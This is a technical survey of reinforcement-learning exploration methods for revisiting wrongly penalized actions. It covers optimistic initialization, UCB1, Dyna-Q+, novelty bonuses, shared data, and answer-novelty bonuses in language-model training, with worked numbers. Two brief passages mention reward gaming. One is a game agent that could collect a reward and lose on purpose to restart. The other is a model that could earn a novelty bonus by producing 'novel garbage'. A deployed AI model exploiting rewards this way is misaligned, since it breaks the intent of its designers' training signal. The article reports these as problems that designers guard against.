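| Starting value | Straight losses needed to drop the risky action | Chance of starting that way | Most tries spent on the bad action |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
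| 1 | 3 | 1 in 125 | 4 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 in 78,000 | 9 |
| 5 | 14 | 1 in 6 billion | 17 |

Optimistic estimates can slow learning much more in problems with many situations. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains that a situation looks bad only once all its actions look bad, which takes a long time if those actions lead to other situations that still look good.

### When the protection wears off

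With a step size of 0.1, the starting value has a weight of 0.9ⁿ in an action's estimate after *n* tries, which falls to 10% after 22 tries and 1% after 44. From then on, the risky estimate fluctuates around 0.6 with the standard deviation of about 0.18 found earlier. If it is below 0.67, a single loss takes it below 0.5, where it stops changing.

Once the agent has tried the risky action 28 times, the three straight losses described earlier are enough to make it stop, even if all 28 tries were wins. A run of three losses takes 155 more tries on average to occur. The agent therefore abandons the action after at most 183 tries on average, and earns at most about 18 units of reward more than an agent that never tried it. Always taking the risky action would earn 1,000 units more than never trying it over 10,000 choices.

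Averaging over all tries reduces this risk, but a plain average discards the starting value at the first try, so the estimate would still drop to −1 after that try for 20% of agents. The designer can instead count the starting value as several imaginary tries. If it counts as ten tries that each gave 2, the risky action's estimate ever falls to 0.5 or below in only about 1.3% of runs.

The drawback is that the average adapts slowly. Suppose the risky action has averaged 0.6 over 1,000 tries and its chance of winning then drops to 20%. The average needs about 91 more tries to fall below 0.5, and the agent gives up an average of 1.1 units on each. If the drop came after 10,000 tries, the average would need about 910 more. With a constant step size of 0.1, the expected estimate falls below 0.5 after one try.

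If the odds later recover, neither agent returns to the action. A high initial estimate protects an action from early bad luck, but not from a penalty that arrives after the optimism has worn off. *2.5 Optimistic Initial Values*, a set of notes on Sutton and Barto's textbook, calls the drive to explore "inherently temporary" for this reason. The drive fades only as the agent tries actions, so when values are stored in a table, an untried action keeps its full starting value even after a million steps. A developer who suspects a late penalty can manually reset that action's estimate to 2, which gives it at least seven new tries.

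### How high the start must be

Even-Dar and Mansour (2001), in *Convergence of Optimistic and Incremental Q-Learning*, proved that a greedy Q-learning agent can reach a nearly best policy if its estimates start at

V_max / [(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) … (1 − α_T)]

V_max is the largest possible discounted total reward, T is the number of tries of an action during which the designer wants its estimate to stay optimistic, and α₁ to α_T are the step sizes for those tries. The product in the denominator is the weight the initial estimate still has after T tries. Dividing by it keeps the estimate at or above V_max throughout those tries, even if every reward is the lowest possible.

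T must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, later noise never pulls an estimate more than a chosen margin below the true value. The proof then shows that no action is ever undervalued by more than ε. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and a known maximum, that every situation can be reached from every other, and that step sizes shrink as an action is tried more often. With a constant step size, the noise never dies out, so no T is large enough.

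The guarantee can make the agent lose a lot of reward. The last section found that about 400 tries are needed to tell the risky action from the safe one. With step sizes of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and rewards shifted so that the lowest is 0, guaranteeing 400 tries requires a starting estimate of 801 on the original scale. The agent then takes the safe action about 8,000 times before that action's estimate falls to 0.6, and loses about 800 units of reward. Starting with ten imaginary tries of 2 instead loses only about 14 units, but leaves the 1.3% risk.

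### R-MAX and delayed Q-learning

Other optimistic methods limit how long the agent can perform badly. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) introduced R-MAX, which learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-MAX marks an action in a given situation as unknown until the agent has tried it there a set number of times. In the model, an unknown action gives the highest possible reward and leads to an imaginary situation where the agent keeps receiving that reward forever.

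The agent follows the best plan in this model, which never underestimates the reward available in the real environment. The plan's predicted reward is therefore at least that of the best real policy, and the prediction can be wrong only if the plan reaches an unknown action. If that is unlikely, the agent earns close to the best possible reward, and if it is likely, the agent soon learns something new. This learning must eventually end because the number of unknown actions is limited.

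Brafman and Tennenholtz assume that the agent knows the highest possible reward and always knows which situation it is in. They consider their results interesting mainly when the agent can get from any situation to any other. Their version also records an action's reward the first time the agent tries it, which works if rewards are fixed. In the running example, it would record −1 after an unlucky first try and never correct it.

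A later version of R-MAX, in Strehl, Li and Littman's *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (2009), averages the first *m* rewards instead. In the running example, *m* must be about 350 to reduce the chance of ranking the risky action below the safe one to 1%. This version ignores everything after the first *m* tries, so a late run of bad luck can't lower an estimate. But the estimate also wouldn't fall if the risky action really got worse, so the agent would keep taking that action.

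*PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Strehl, Li and colleagues, 2006) had earlier introduced delayed Q-learning, which needs no model. It also starts with high estimates, but it waits until the agent has tried an action *m* times and then averages the *m* results. If the estimate is at least 2ε₁ above that average, where ε₁ is a small margin, it drops to the average plus ε₁. Otherwise it stays the same, so estimates can only fall. Large batches make it rare for an estimate to fall through bad luck, but if a batch comes from a period when the odds really were bad, the estimate cannot rise again when they improve.

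For both methods, Strehl and colleagues bound the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ε worse than the best one. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

- R-MAX: S²A / (ε³(1 − γ)⁶)
- delayed Q-learning: SA / (ε⁴(1 − γ)⁸)

where S is the number of situations and A the number of actions. Delayed Q-learning has the better bound when S exceeds 1/(ε(1 − γ)²), which is 1,000 for ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. The bounds say nothing about when the bad steps occur, so a long stretch of good behavior doesn't prove that they are over.

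These are worst-case figures and can be far too high to plan with. The original R-MAX analysis requires 64 billion tries of each action for a problem with ten situations, a planning horizon of ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an allowed error of 0.1. Brafman and Tennenholtz wrote that they had little intuition about how well the method would do in practice.

Prior knowledge can reduce the exploration that optimistic estimates require. If a designer knows that an action can't be worth more than 0.3, its estimate can start there, and the agent may never need to try it. The theory requires the starting value to be a true upper bound. Starting the risky action at 0.3 when it is worth more would create the undervaluation that optimism is supposed to prevent.

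### Why neural networks lose their optimism

In a neural network, shared parameters can lower an action's optimistic initial estimate before the agent has tried the action. Suppose that, in the earlier example of features with an overlap of 0.8, both estimates start at 2, and the agent first meets situations in which only the safe action is available. As it learns that the safe action gives 0.5, the safe estimate falls by 1.5, which lowers the risky estimate by 1.2, to 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, two losses would then take the risky estimate below 0.5, compared with seven from a starting estimate of 2.

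Rashid, Peng and colleagues (2020), in *Optimistic Exploration even with a Pessimistic Initialisation*, showed the problem on a simple curve-fitting task. They set ten networks to output values near 3 everywhere, then trained them on a few points. Away from those points, the outputs did not stay high, and they differed greatly from network to network. Standard networks start with outputs near zero, which is the lowest possible value if rewards are never negative.

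The usual remedy at the time was to add a bonus to the reward for rarely visited situations. But the agent receives such a bonus only after it has taken an action, which can make a familiar action look better still next to an untried one. Rashid and colleagues instead added the optimism outside the network:

Q⁺ = Q + C / (N + 1)^M

Q is the network's estimate, N counts how often the agent has taken the action in that situation, C sets the size of the bonus, and M sets how fast it fades. The agent uses Q⁺ to pick actions, so it tries new ones in its current situation. It also uses Q⁺ for the next situation in the update target, so it returns to situations where some actions are still untried. The paper also keeps the reward bonus, and proves that without it, or without optimism in choosing actions, the loss can grow in proportion to time even on simple problems.

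In the running example, with Q starting at 0, C = 2 and M = 1, two losses at the start lower Q⁺ for the risky action to 0.48, and the agent drops it. With M = 0.5, the agent drops it after five losses. Either way, N stops rising once the agent avoids the action, so the action's bonus stays fixed and can't bring the agent back. A bonus that grows while an action goes untried, as in UCB1, can lead the agent to try it again.

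The method did better than DQN with reward bonuses alone on tasks where rewards are rare. But it needs a count for every action in every situation, and in large problems such as video games, two situations are hardly ever identical. Rashid and colleagues therefore counted groups of similar situations, so the result depends on how well the grouping separates new situations from familiar ones.

### Newer ways to keep untried actions attractive

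Later methods replace the counts with a network's prediction errors. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) give the agent several fixed random networks and train a second network to predict each one. An action's bonus is its largest prediction error times a constant. Errors tend to be large for actions unlike any the agent has taken, so these actions get a bonus before the agent first tries them. They prove that, with a large enough constant, the starting value of any given action exceeds any chosen level with high probability.

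If the predictors simply copied the random networks, the errors would shrink too quickly. The predictors therefore learn from an invented reward,

f(s, a) − γ f(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. Adding up these rewards along a path cancels everything except f(s, a), so *f* is exactly the value the predictor should learn. But the predictor has to learn it by bootstrapping, at about the same pace as the agent's real estimates, and an action that leads to unfamiliar situations keeps a larger error.

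They tested this on DeepSea, a grid where an agent has to go right at every step to reach the far corner. An agent that moves at random gets there on a 50-by-50 grid about once in 10¹⁵ attempts. With all rewards removed, their agent visited all 1,275 reachable positions within 10,000 episodes, while two methods based on reward bonuses largely stopped finding new ones early on. On six Atari games the differences were smaller, and other methods sometimes did better. The value bonuses always went to zero in their experiments, as intended, although no theory guarantees it. After that, the agent has no optimism left to offset a new penalty.

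Prediction errors can also vanish too early. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found that common methods for measuring a network's uncertainty gave near-zero estimates in the gaps between clusters of data, where confidence was unjustified. Their method, DEVOTE, uses random functions with an adjustable length scale, which sets how far the effect of one observation spreads. If the scale were too long, an agent would treat an untried action as familiar because it had tried similar ones.

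DEVOTE also keeps the uncertainty separate from the reward estimates and regularly moves part of the exploring networks' weights back toward random values so that the networks keep their ability to learn. It explored more than the other methods on two of three reward-free tasks and matched the best method on DeepSea. It also earned the highest return on two simulated robot tasks in which an easy reward leads agents away from a better one. Diaz-Bone and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee.

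Designers may not need to know much about a task to set optimistic starting estimates. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) builds optimism into the network's prior and has the agent act on value functions drawn at random from its beliefs. On tasks of up to 50 steps, the only task information the prior needed was the highest possible reward. *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) combines reward bonuses with an R-MAX-style optimistic model, because bonuses alone can make the estimates grow without limit.

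Even so, the guarantees for tabular methods don't carry over directly to large problems. The overview *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes exploration with neural networks as relying on various heuristics. A developer who uses one of these methods should therefore log the bonus for the avoided action. If it is already near zero after a handful of tries, the network has probably lowered it by generalizing from other actions.

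## Adding exploration bonuses

Optimistic starting values lose their effect as the agent tries its actions, so they don't help with a penalty that arrives late. An exploration bonus can help because the agent recomputes it throughout the run. To bring the agent back to a penalized action, the bonus must be large enough to offset the penalty, and it must be assigned to the action itself, not only to the state it leads to. If the environment can change, the bonus must also grow while the agent avoids the action.

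### How UCB1 returns to a neglected action

The best-known bonus rule is UCB1, whose averages keep the slowly fading low bias described earlier. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced it for rewards between 0 and 1. The agent tries every action once and from then on takes the action with the highest

average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

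where *t* is the number of choices so far and *n* is how many of them were this action. The second term is a margin of error. The chance that the average lies below the action's true mean by more than this margin is at most 1/t⁴, so the sum is a value that the true mean almost certainly doesn't exceed.

Each time the agent tries an action, that action's *n* rises and its margin shrinks. While the agent takes other actions, *n* stays the same and ln *t* keeps rising, so a neglected action's margin grows without limit. The favorite's margin shrinks because its *n* rises almost as fast as *t*. Eventually the neglected action has the higher total, and the agent tries it again.

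Rewards in the running example range from −1 to 1, a range twice as wide as the one assumed, so the margin has to double. After one loss on the risky action and one safe choice, the totals are 1.36 for the risky action and 2.86 for the safe one. After four safe choices, the totals are 2.59 for the risky action and 2.29 for the safe one, so the agent goes back to the risky action.

The wait is much longer if the low average comes from many tries. Ignoring the favorite's margin, the agent returns when *t* reaches about

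exp(n × gap² / 2)

where the gap is the difference between the two averages on the 0-to-1 scale. Suppose the risky action wins only 20% of the time, which makes the gap 0.55. Each try then multiplies *t* by about 1.16. After a million steps the agent has tried the action about 90 times, and the next try is about 160,000 steps away. If the odds improve to 80% in the meantime, the agent won't notice until then. A win on that try raises the average by more than it lowers the margin, so the agent takes the action again at once, while a loss starts another long wait.

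Auer and colleagues also tested a version of UCB1 with a smaller margin, based on each action's observed variance. It did substantially better than the original in nearly all their experiments, though they couldn't prove a bound for it. In the running example, it goes back to the risky action after 29 safe choices instead of four.

### Matching the bonus to the size of the penalty

Suppose a designer uses the margin intended for rewards between 0 and 1, and a faulty sensor reports −10 on the agent's only try of the risky action. The margin must reach 10.5 before the action can compete with the safe action's 0.5. Setting √(2 ln t) = 10.5 gives t ≈ e⁵⁵, or about 10²⁴ steps. At a million steps per second, that would take about 28 billion years.

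Multiplying the margin by the actual range of rewards, here 11, makes the agent retry the penalized action after five safe choices. But the number of tries an inferior action gets grows with the square of the margin, so an action slightly worse than the favorite may get up to 121 times as many. Clipping rewards at −1 before averaging them takes fewer tries of inferior actions and works if −10 can only be a sensor error, but it would hide how bad the action is if −10 is a real outcome.

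### Bonuses in Q-learning

In a problem with many steps, an action may look bad only because the agent hasn't yet explored what to do afterwards. The bonus therefore has to carry over from later situations to earlier ones. Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, achieve this by putting it into the Q-learning update. They consider episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and start every estimate at H. After the *n*th try of an action in a situation, the update is

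new estimate = (1 − αₙ) × old estimate + αₙ × [reward + value of next situation + c√(H³ι/n)]

The value of the next situation is the highest estimate among its actions, capped at H. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus, and ι is the logarithm of SAT/*p*, where S and A are the numbers of situations and actions, T is the planned number of steps and *p* is the allowed probability of failure. A situation with barely tried actions keeps a high value, which also raises the estimates of actions that lead to it.

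The step size αₙ is (H + 1)/(H + n). For ten-step episodes, it is still 0.1 after 100 tries, whereas a plain average would use 0.01. The larger step size gives more weight to recent results, which build on better estimates of later situations. With a plain average, the known guarantees require a number of samples that grows exponentially with H.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, the method's total loss is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT). A more refined bonus lowers this to √(H³SAT) in long runs, and no method can do better than √(H²SAT) in the worst case. By contrast, Q-learning that starts at zero and explores at random can keep losing reward for on the order of A^(H/2) steps, which is about a million with two actions and 40-step episodes. *Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (2025) lists later refinements, including one with optimal sample complexity.

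Unlike UCB1's bonus, this one stays constant while the agent avoids an action, because T is fixed in advance and *n* counts only the action's own tries. The agent returns to the action only if its estimates of the alternatives fall. This is enough in an unchanging environment, because the estimates are very unlikely to drop below the true values of the best policy.

An exploration bonus isn't enough if the action improves later. If the risky action wins 20% of the time, with rewards rescaled to 0–1, c = 1, a million planned steps and p = 1%, the agent tries it about 110 times and then never again. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another Q-learning method whose bonus depends in the same way on how many times the action has been tried.

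### Measuring novelty in large problems

Because screens in a video game hardly ever repeat, Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, estimate counts with a model that gives each screen a probability. If this probability is ρ before the model learns from the screen and ρ′ afterwards, the estimated count is

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

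"Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation" estimates N, the number of times an agent has seen a screen, from how much a model's predicted probability of that screen rises after the model trains on it once more. A rise from 1% to 1.98% corresponds to one earlier visit. The agent receives a bonus of 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.05 after one visit. In Montezuma's Revenge, where most earlier agents scored close to zero, the agent learned within 50 million frames to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms consistently. The paper also cites Kolter and Ng's proof that an agent whose bonus shrinks as fast as 1/N explores too little to guarantee a near-optimal policy.

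*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) uses prediction errors instead of counts. As with the value bonuses in the last section, one network learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. Here, though, both networks take only the observation as input, and the prediction error is added to the reward. Because the random network never changes, the method avoids the "noisy-TV" problem, in which an agent rewarded for failing to predict what comes next keeps watching static. The paper's best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms.

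The raw errors vary greatly between games and over a run, so Burda and colleagues divide them by a running estimate of their spread. This makes the bonus easier to tune, but the designer still has to compare it with the size of the penalties. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) reports that the errors are uneven across situations from the start, and that inconsistencies after long training limit deeper exploration.

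Whether bonuses continue past "game over" affects how willingly the agent takes risks. If they stop there, the agent may lose all future bonuses by making a dangerous move toward a new room, which can make it too cautious. Burda and colleagues let the bonuses carry over into the next game, and their agents explored more rooms. They still stopped the game's own rewards at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, lose on purpose and start again.

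### Attaching the bonus to the action

Both of these novelty bonuses depend on the situation the agent reaches. They can help if the avoided action leads somewhere new, but a penalized action often leads somewhere familiar. In the running example, both actions lead back to the same choice, so they receive the same bonus, and the gap of 1.5 between their estimates remains however large the bonus is.

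Adding a bonus to the reward can widen the gap, since only the actions the agent takes receive it. The count-based bonus of Rashid and colleagues, described in the last section, avoids this because each action has its own bonus, which applies when the agent chooses between actions.

A developer can test for the problem by computing the bonus for the avoided action and the preferred one in the same situation. If the two bonuses are equal, they can't change which action the agent picks.

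### Bonuses that grow with time

Sutton's Dyna-Q+ bases its bonus on how long ago the agent last tried an action. It is a version of Dyna-Q, the planning agent in the maze experiments described earlier. When it plans, it adds

κ√τ

to the modeled reward of each action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that situation and κ is a small constant. Because the bonus enters the planning, the agent may walk a long way to test an action it hasn't tried for a while.

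Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut that Dyna-Q missed, and it also collected more reward in the maze with the blocked path. The model stores only the latest result of each action, so trying an action once was enough to correct the stored result.

In the running example, the gap is 1.5 after the first loss. With κ = 0.01, the bonus offsets this gap when √τ = 150, which takes 22,500 steps. The wait grows with the square of the gap. The table compares this wait with UCB1's, using the margin for rewards between 0 and 1 and assuming that all earlier tries came at the start of the run.

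| Gap between the estimates | Steps with UCB1, one earlier try | Steps with UCB1, ten earlier tries | Steps with 0.01√τ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 12 | 97,000 | 22,500 |
| 3 | 190 | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 90,000 |
| 10.5 | 10²⁴ | 10²³⁹ | 1.1 million |

UCB1 retries a penalized action sooner than the recency bonus does when the value gap is small and the low estimate comes from a single try. The recency bonus doesn't depend on how many tries produced the low estimate, so the wait before a retry stays manageable even after a long bad period.

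One retry may not be enough when rewards are noisy, and the wait starts over after each retry. With a step size of 0.1, the 27 tries calculated earlier would take about 107,000 steps in all. With a plain average that contains only the first loss, three wins raise the estimate to match the safe action's after about 25,000 steps.

The constant κ also has to suit the size of the problem. With 22,500 combinations of situation and action, an agent that did nothing but test them would return to each only once every 22,500 steps. In larger problems, a κ of 0.01 would therefore keep the agent testing almost all the time. Sutton and Barto suggest, as an exercise, using the bonus only when the agent picks an action. This keeps bonuses out of the value estimates, which makes them easier to interpret, but the agent then tests only actions available in its current situation.

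Discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB adapt UCB1 to changing environments by reducing the weight of old results or dropping them. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past result by a factor slightly below 1 at each step. While an action goes untried, its average stays the same because all its results lose weight at the same rate, but its count shrinks toward zero and its margin grows. With a factor of 0.999, an agent well into its run would retry the action that gave −10 after about 2,100 steps instead of 10²⁴.

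Sliding-window UCB uses only the most recent steps, say the last 1,000. Once an action's last try drops out of the window, its count is zero and the agent has to try it again, however bad the penalty was.

### What retries cost when the penalty was deserved

Suppose the risky action really is worth −0.6, so each try earns 1.1 less than the safe action. The table gives approximate figures for a million steps, with UCB margins scaled to rewards between −1 and 1.

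| Rule | Tries | Reward lost | Steps between tries at the end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UCB1 | 90 | 100 | 160,000 |
| Recency bonus, κ = 0.01 | 83 | 91 | 12,100 |
| Sliding window of 100,000 steps | 720 | 790 | 1,400 |
| Discounted UCB, factor 0.999 | 31,000 | 34,000 | 32 |
| 10% random choices | 50,000 | 55,000 | 20 |

UCB1 and the recency bonus lose about the same amount of reward here, but UCB1 makes half its tries in the first thousand steps. Over another million steps, UCB1 would lose about 5 more units and the recency bonus another 91. Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1's expected number of tries of an inferior action is at most 8 ln T / gap² plus a constant of about 4, which comes to 370 here. Wang and colleagues show that rules that explore more leave less bias in the averages but lose more reward.

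The agent loses more total reward to slightly bad actions than to terrible ones, because it tries the slightly bad ones more often. With the recency bonus, the loss per step is κ²/gap, where the gap is how much worse the action is than the best one. If the gap is only 0.1, the agent tries the action every 100 steps and loses 1,000 units of reward over a million steps.

These figures apply only if no single try can do irreversible harm, because UCB1 and its variants keep returning to the action. Novelty bonuses can also reward the failure itself. Burda and colleagues saw their bonus spike when the agent lost a life.

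### Rare answers in language-model training

An exploration bonus depends on what a language model has already tried, unlike an entropy bonus, which rewards variety in general. Counting how often a model has produced each whole text is impractical because almost every text is new. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) therefore counts final answers to mathematics questions. The models in the paper gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even with many samples.

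They found that a model loses variety even on questions it has never solved. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so this loss must come from training on other questions. To counter it, they add a bonus to each answer's advantage,

c × min(1, 1/√N)

where N is how often the model has given that final answer to that question during training, and *c* is 0.1 or 0.2. The bonus affects only the reasoning before the answer, not the answer's own tokens, which makes it harder to earn by simply writing down odd answers.

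The bonus is small compared with a typical penalty. In the earlier example of eight answers with one wrong, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65, and the bonus raises it by at most 0.2. The bonus matters more when all eight answers are wrong.

This plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that returning to wrong answers is harmful. The answer checker always gives the same answer the same score, so a single zero is enough to establish that answer's value. In the running example, by contrast, one loss is weak evidence of an action's value. Rewarding an agent for retrying an action makes sense only if the penalty might have resulted from bad luck, become outdated or been wrongly assigned.

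They therefore tried subtracting a baseline from the bonus, either the average bonus of the other answers in the group or a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until its fourth appearance and a negative one afterward. Another version, batch exploration, ignores the history and penalizes an answer for matching others in its group. The table gives test results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the harder of the two main question sets, averaged over three runs.

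| Bonus | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Pass@32, best checkpoint | Accuracy, end | Pass@32, end |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 40.3% | 62.7% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Plain | 39.7% | 62.7% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Minus group average | 40.7% | 63.3% | 40.7% | 60.3% |
| Minus constant | 41.9% | 64.2% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Batch | 41.3% | 63.1% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The gains are modest, and the final pass@32 scores varied by about a point between runs. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the version with a constant raised final accuracy more, from 19.6% to 24.2%. The method also needs questions with a limited number of possible answers that a program can check.

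Several later methods reward novelty only in correct answers. *ExTra* (2026) does this so that novelty never ranks a wrong answer above a right one, and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* also caps the bonus at 20% of the full reward. These bonuses can protect an unusual approach that works. But an approach that has brought only penalties so far gets no bonus, so these methods don't encourage the model to retry it.

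*Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the weights by difficulty instead. If few attempts at a question succeed, the method gives rare responses more weight. If most succeed, it reinforces the successes less and penalizes common errors more.

A bonus may also be unnecessary. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested one on a document-search agent, which received extra reward for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. After training with the bonus, the agent could solve four new problems but could no longer solve three others. Training on the task reward alone gave a larger gain. The untrained model already used 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, so the bonus could add little.

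Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) found in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* that rewarding novelty in wrong answers made training unstable, because a model could raise its reward by producing "novel garbage". Even a bonus for correct answers alone lowered a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 62.6% to 62.2%. It also lowered the model's scores on general tests below what they were before training.

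Their remedy is to give the bonus to a separate model, the explorer. A second model, the student, learns from up to 500 of the explorer's shortest correct solutions and then trains with a reward for correctness alone. The student never sees the explorer's failed attempts, so they can't make it less likely to try an approach. With four rounds of this process and the same number of reinforcement-learning updates as ordinary training, the student reached 66.5%, and its pass@64 rose to 87.6%, compared with 81.1% for ordinary training. Ordinary training with four times as many updates reached only 63.6% and 82.8%.

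## Using data collected by other policies

An agent that uses an off-policy method such as Q-learning can learn from the results of another policy that has already taken the penalized action. The agent then doesn't have to gather the missing evidence itself, as it would with an exploration bonus.

### What the data must contain

The data must cover the avoided action in the situations where the agent avoids it, come from current conditions, and continue long enough after the action to show what it leads to.

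In the running example, suppose the agent keeps a plain average and lost the one time it tried the risky action. The table shows the expected average after the agent adds different sets of data.

| Data added to the one loss | Expected average for the risky action |
|---|---:|
| 1,000 safe choices | −1 |
| 50 risky choices at the current odds (80% wins) | 0.57 |
| 50 risky choices from a time when it won 20% | −0.61 |
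| 50 of each kind of risky choice | −0.01 |

At the current odds, the expected average rises above the safe action's 0.5 after 16 outside tries. But with only 16, the actual average exceeds 0.5 just 60% of the time, so it is better to have several hundred, as in a direct test.

Logged data can give a wrong estimate of an action's value even when the log includes that action. For example, a person may take a risky action only after noticing something the agent can't observe, such as an odd noise from a machine. The action then has good results in the log, but the agent would get worse results because it can't tell when to take it. Also, if the other policy chose its actions in response to earlier results, plain averages of the logged results have the usual downward bias. Inverse-probability weighting can remove this bias if the log includes the probability with which the policy chose each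 action.

In longer problems, the data also have to cover later choices. In the earlier case, the risky action leads to a second choice, where the agent's usual option earns 0.3 and another earns 0.9. If the data contain the risky action but only the usual option after it, Q-learning estimates the risky action's value as 0.3 and the agent still prefers the safe action. The data must also include the better second option, but that example can come from a different episode or even a different policy, because bootstrapping updates the risky action's value using the estimated value of the best second option.

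*Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (Ball, Smith et al., 2023) notes that logged datasets usually contain only a small subset of the possible situation-action combinations. Before training on a log, a developer should therefore count how often the avoided action appears in the relevant situations. If the count is zero, a neural network will still output a value for the action, but the log contains no evidence for that value.

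### Why replaying the agent's own experience repeats the penalty

Training repeatedly on a replay buffer reuses the same unlucky result each time, so it gives the agent no new evidence for reconsidering an old penalty.

Replay can even make the error larger. With a constant step size of 0.1 and a starting estimate of 0, one loss lowers the risky action's estimate only to −0.1. If the agent keeps training on that loss, the estimate reaches −0.65 after ten updates and −0.99 after 44. The small step size was supposed to limit the effect of a single result, and replay removes that limit. Replay also speeds up recovery once the buffer contains some wins, but an agent that avoids the action doesn't add any.

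Replay can correct one kind of undervaluation, in which an action's value is low because the agent chose poorly afterward. Suppose the agent took the risky action when it could earn only 0.3 at the second choice, and has since learned to earn 0.9 there after reaching it by another route. When it replays the old step, it combines the old reward with its new estimate of what follows, and the risky action's value rises to 0.9 without the agent trying it again. Replay doesn't help if the low value came from bad luck, outdated odds or a misplaced penalty, because the error is then in the stored reward. It also doesn't help if the agent stores the total return of each episode instead of single steps, since the old total stays at 0.3.

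### Sharing data with an agent that explores

A second agent that keeps trying the action can supply the missing results. In *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, Li, Wang and Wang (2025) worked out how much of this data a greedy learner needs. They studied A/B tests in which a company runs two recommendation algorithms on different users and compares the results. Both algorithms usually train on the same pool of data. In their model, each algorithm takes one action per step and adds the result to a shared history.

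Li and colleagues proved that the greedy learner's expected loss stays below a constant, however long the run, if the partner tries the best action more than

(4/gap²) × log T

times in T steps. Here the gap is the difference between the best action and the next best, for rewards between 0 and 1. The partner must reach this number with a probability of at least 1 − c/T² for every T, where *c* is a constant. UCB1 does so, and so does an agent whose share of random choices falls like 1/t, if that share starts high enough.

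The proof depends on the same asymmetry as the hot stove effect. A greedy learner that takes a worse action because the action's average is too high corrects the error itself, but if the best action's average is too low, the partner has to supply the missing results. When the number of samples is fixed at the value given by the formula, a standard bound puts the chance that the best action's average is too low by half the gap at no more than 1/T². These chances add up to a finite number over all steps, so the total loss stays bounded.

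The required number of tries grows only logarithmically, but the logarithm can be multiplied by a large factor. With action values of 0.8 and 0.2, the formula gives about 77 tries in the first thousand steps. In the running example, the values differ by only 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the formula gives about 22,000 tries in the first million steps. These counts are enough for the guarantee, but far fewer may be enough in practice. If the partner chooses at random 10% of the time, it tries the risky action on 5% of steps, so the 16 tries calculated above take about 320 steps.

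The samples also have to arrive early. If the partner starts trying the risky action only after 100,000 steps, the greedy learner can still correct its estimate, but only after losing about 10,000 units of reward. Li and colleagues discuss a related delay for samples of the inferior actions. Earlier work had shown that a learner needs only on the order of log T past samples of each action to keep its loss constant. But a partner such as UCB1 tries inferior actions so rarely that collecting that many samples takes time proportional to the length of the whole run. By then, the greedy learner's loss could have grown in proportion to time. The proof therefore relies on the partner only for samples of the best action, which a good partner tries often.

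Li and colleagues also simulated two actions worth 0.8 and 0.2 over 100 steps, with 10,000 runs. The greedy learner's loss fell sharply when it shared data with an exploring partner, and became lower than the partner's. This comparison of the two algorithms is misleading because the greedy learner gets the partner's discoveries without taking the losses that come from exploring. A company that switched entirely to the greedy algorithm would lose the data that made it work. Li and colleagues suggest watching the average result as the apparent winner's share of users rises. If the average gets worse, the winner may have been depending on the other algorithm's exploration.

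The value of a partner's data also depends on how the partner chooses actions. Two greedy learners that share one history both avoid an action after the same loss, so pooling their data adds no new information about that action.

### Learning from data without acting

The bandit result assumes a separate average for each action. In a neural network, good data from another agent may not be enough. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) demonstrated this with pairs of agents, in a setup named after the tandem bicycle. The active agent played Atari games and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same design but different starting weights, and it trained on the same batches in the same order but never chose an action.

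The data were sufficient for the active agent, but the passive agent generally did much worse across 57 games. The two networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar values to other actions. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of situations on average.

Ostrovski and colleagues also trained one agent, copied it and froze the original. The copy then trained on data from the original, and at first the two behaved identically. The copy's performance collapsed in all but the easiest games, so the gap didn't come from a bad start. It didn't come from too little training either, because training a passive agent more often on the same data made it worse.

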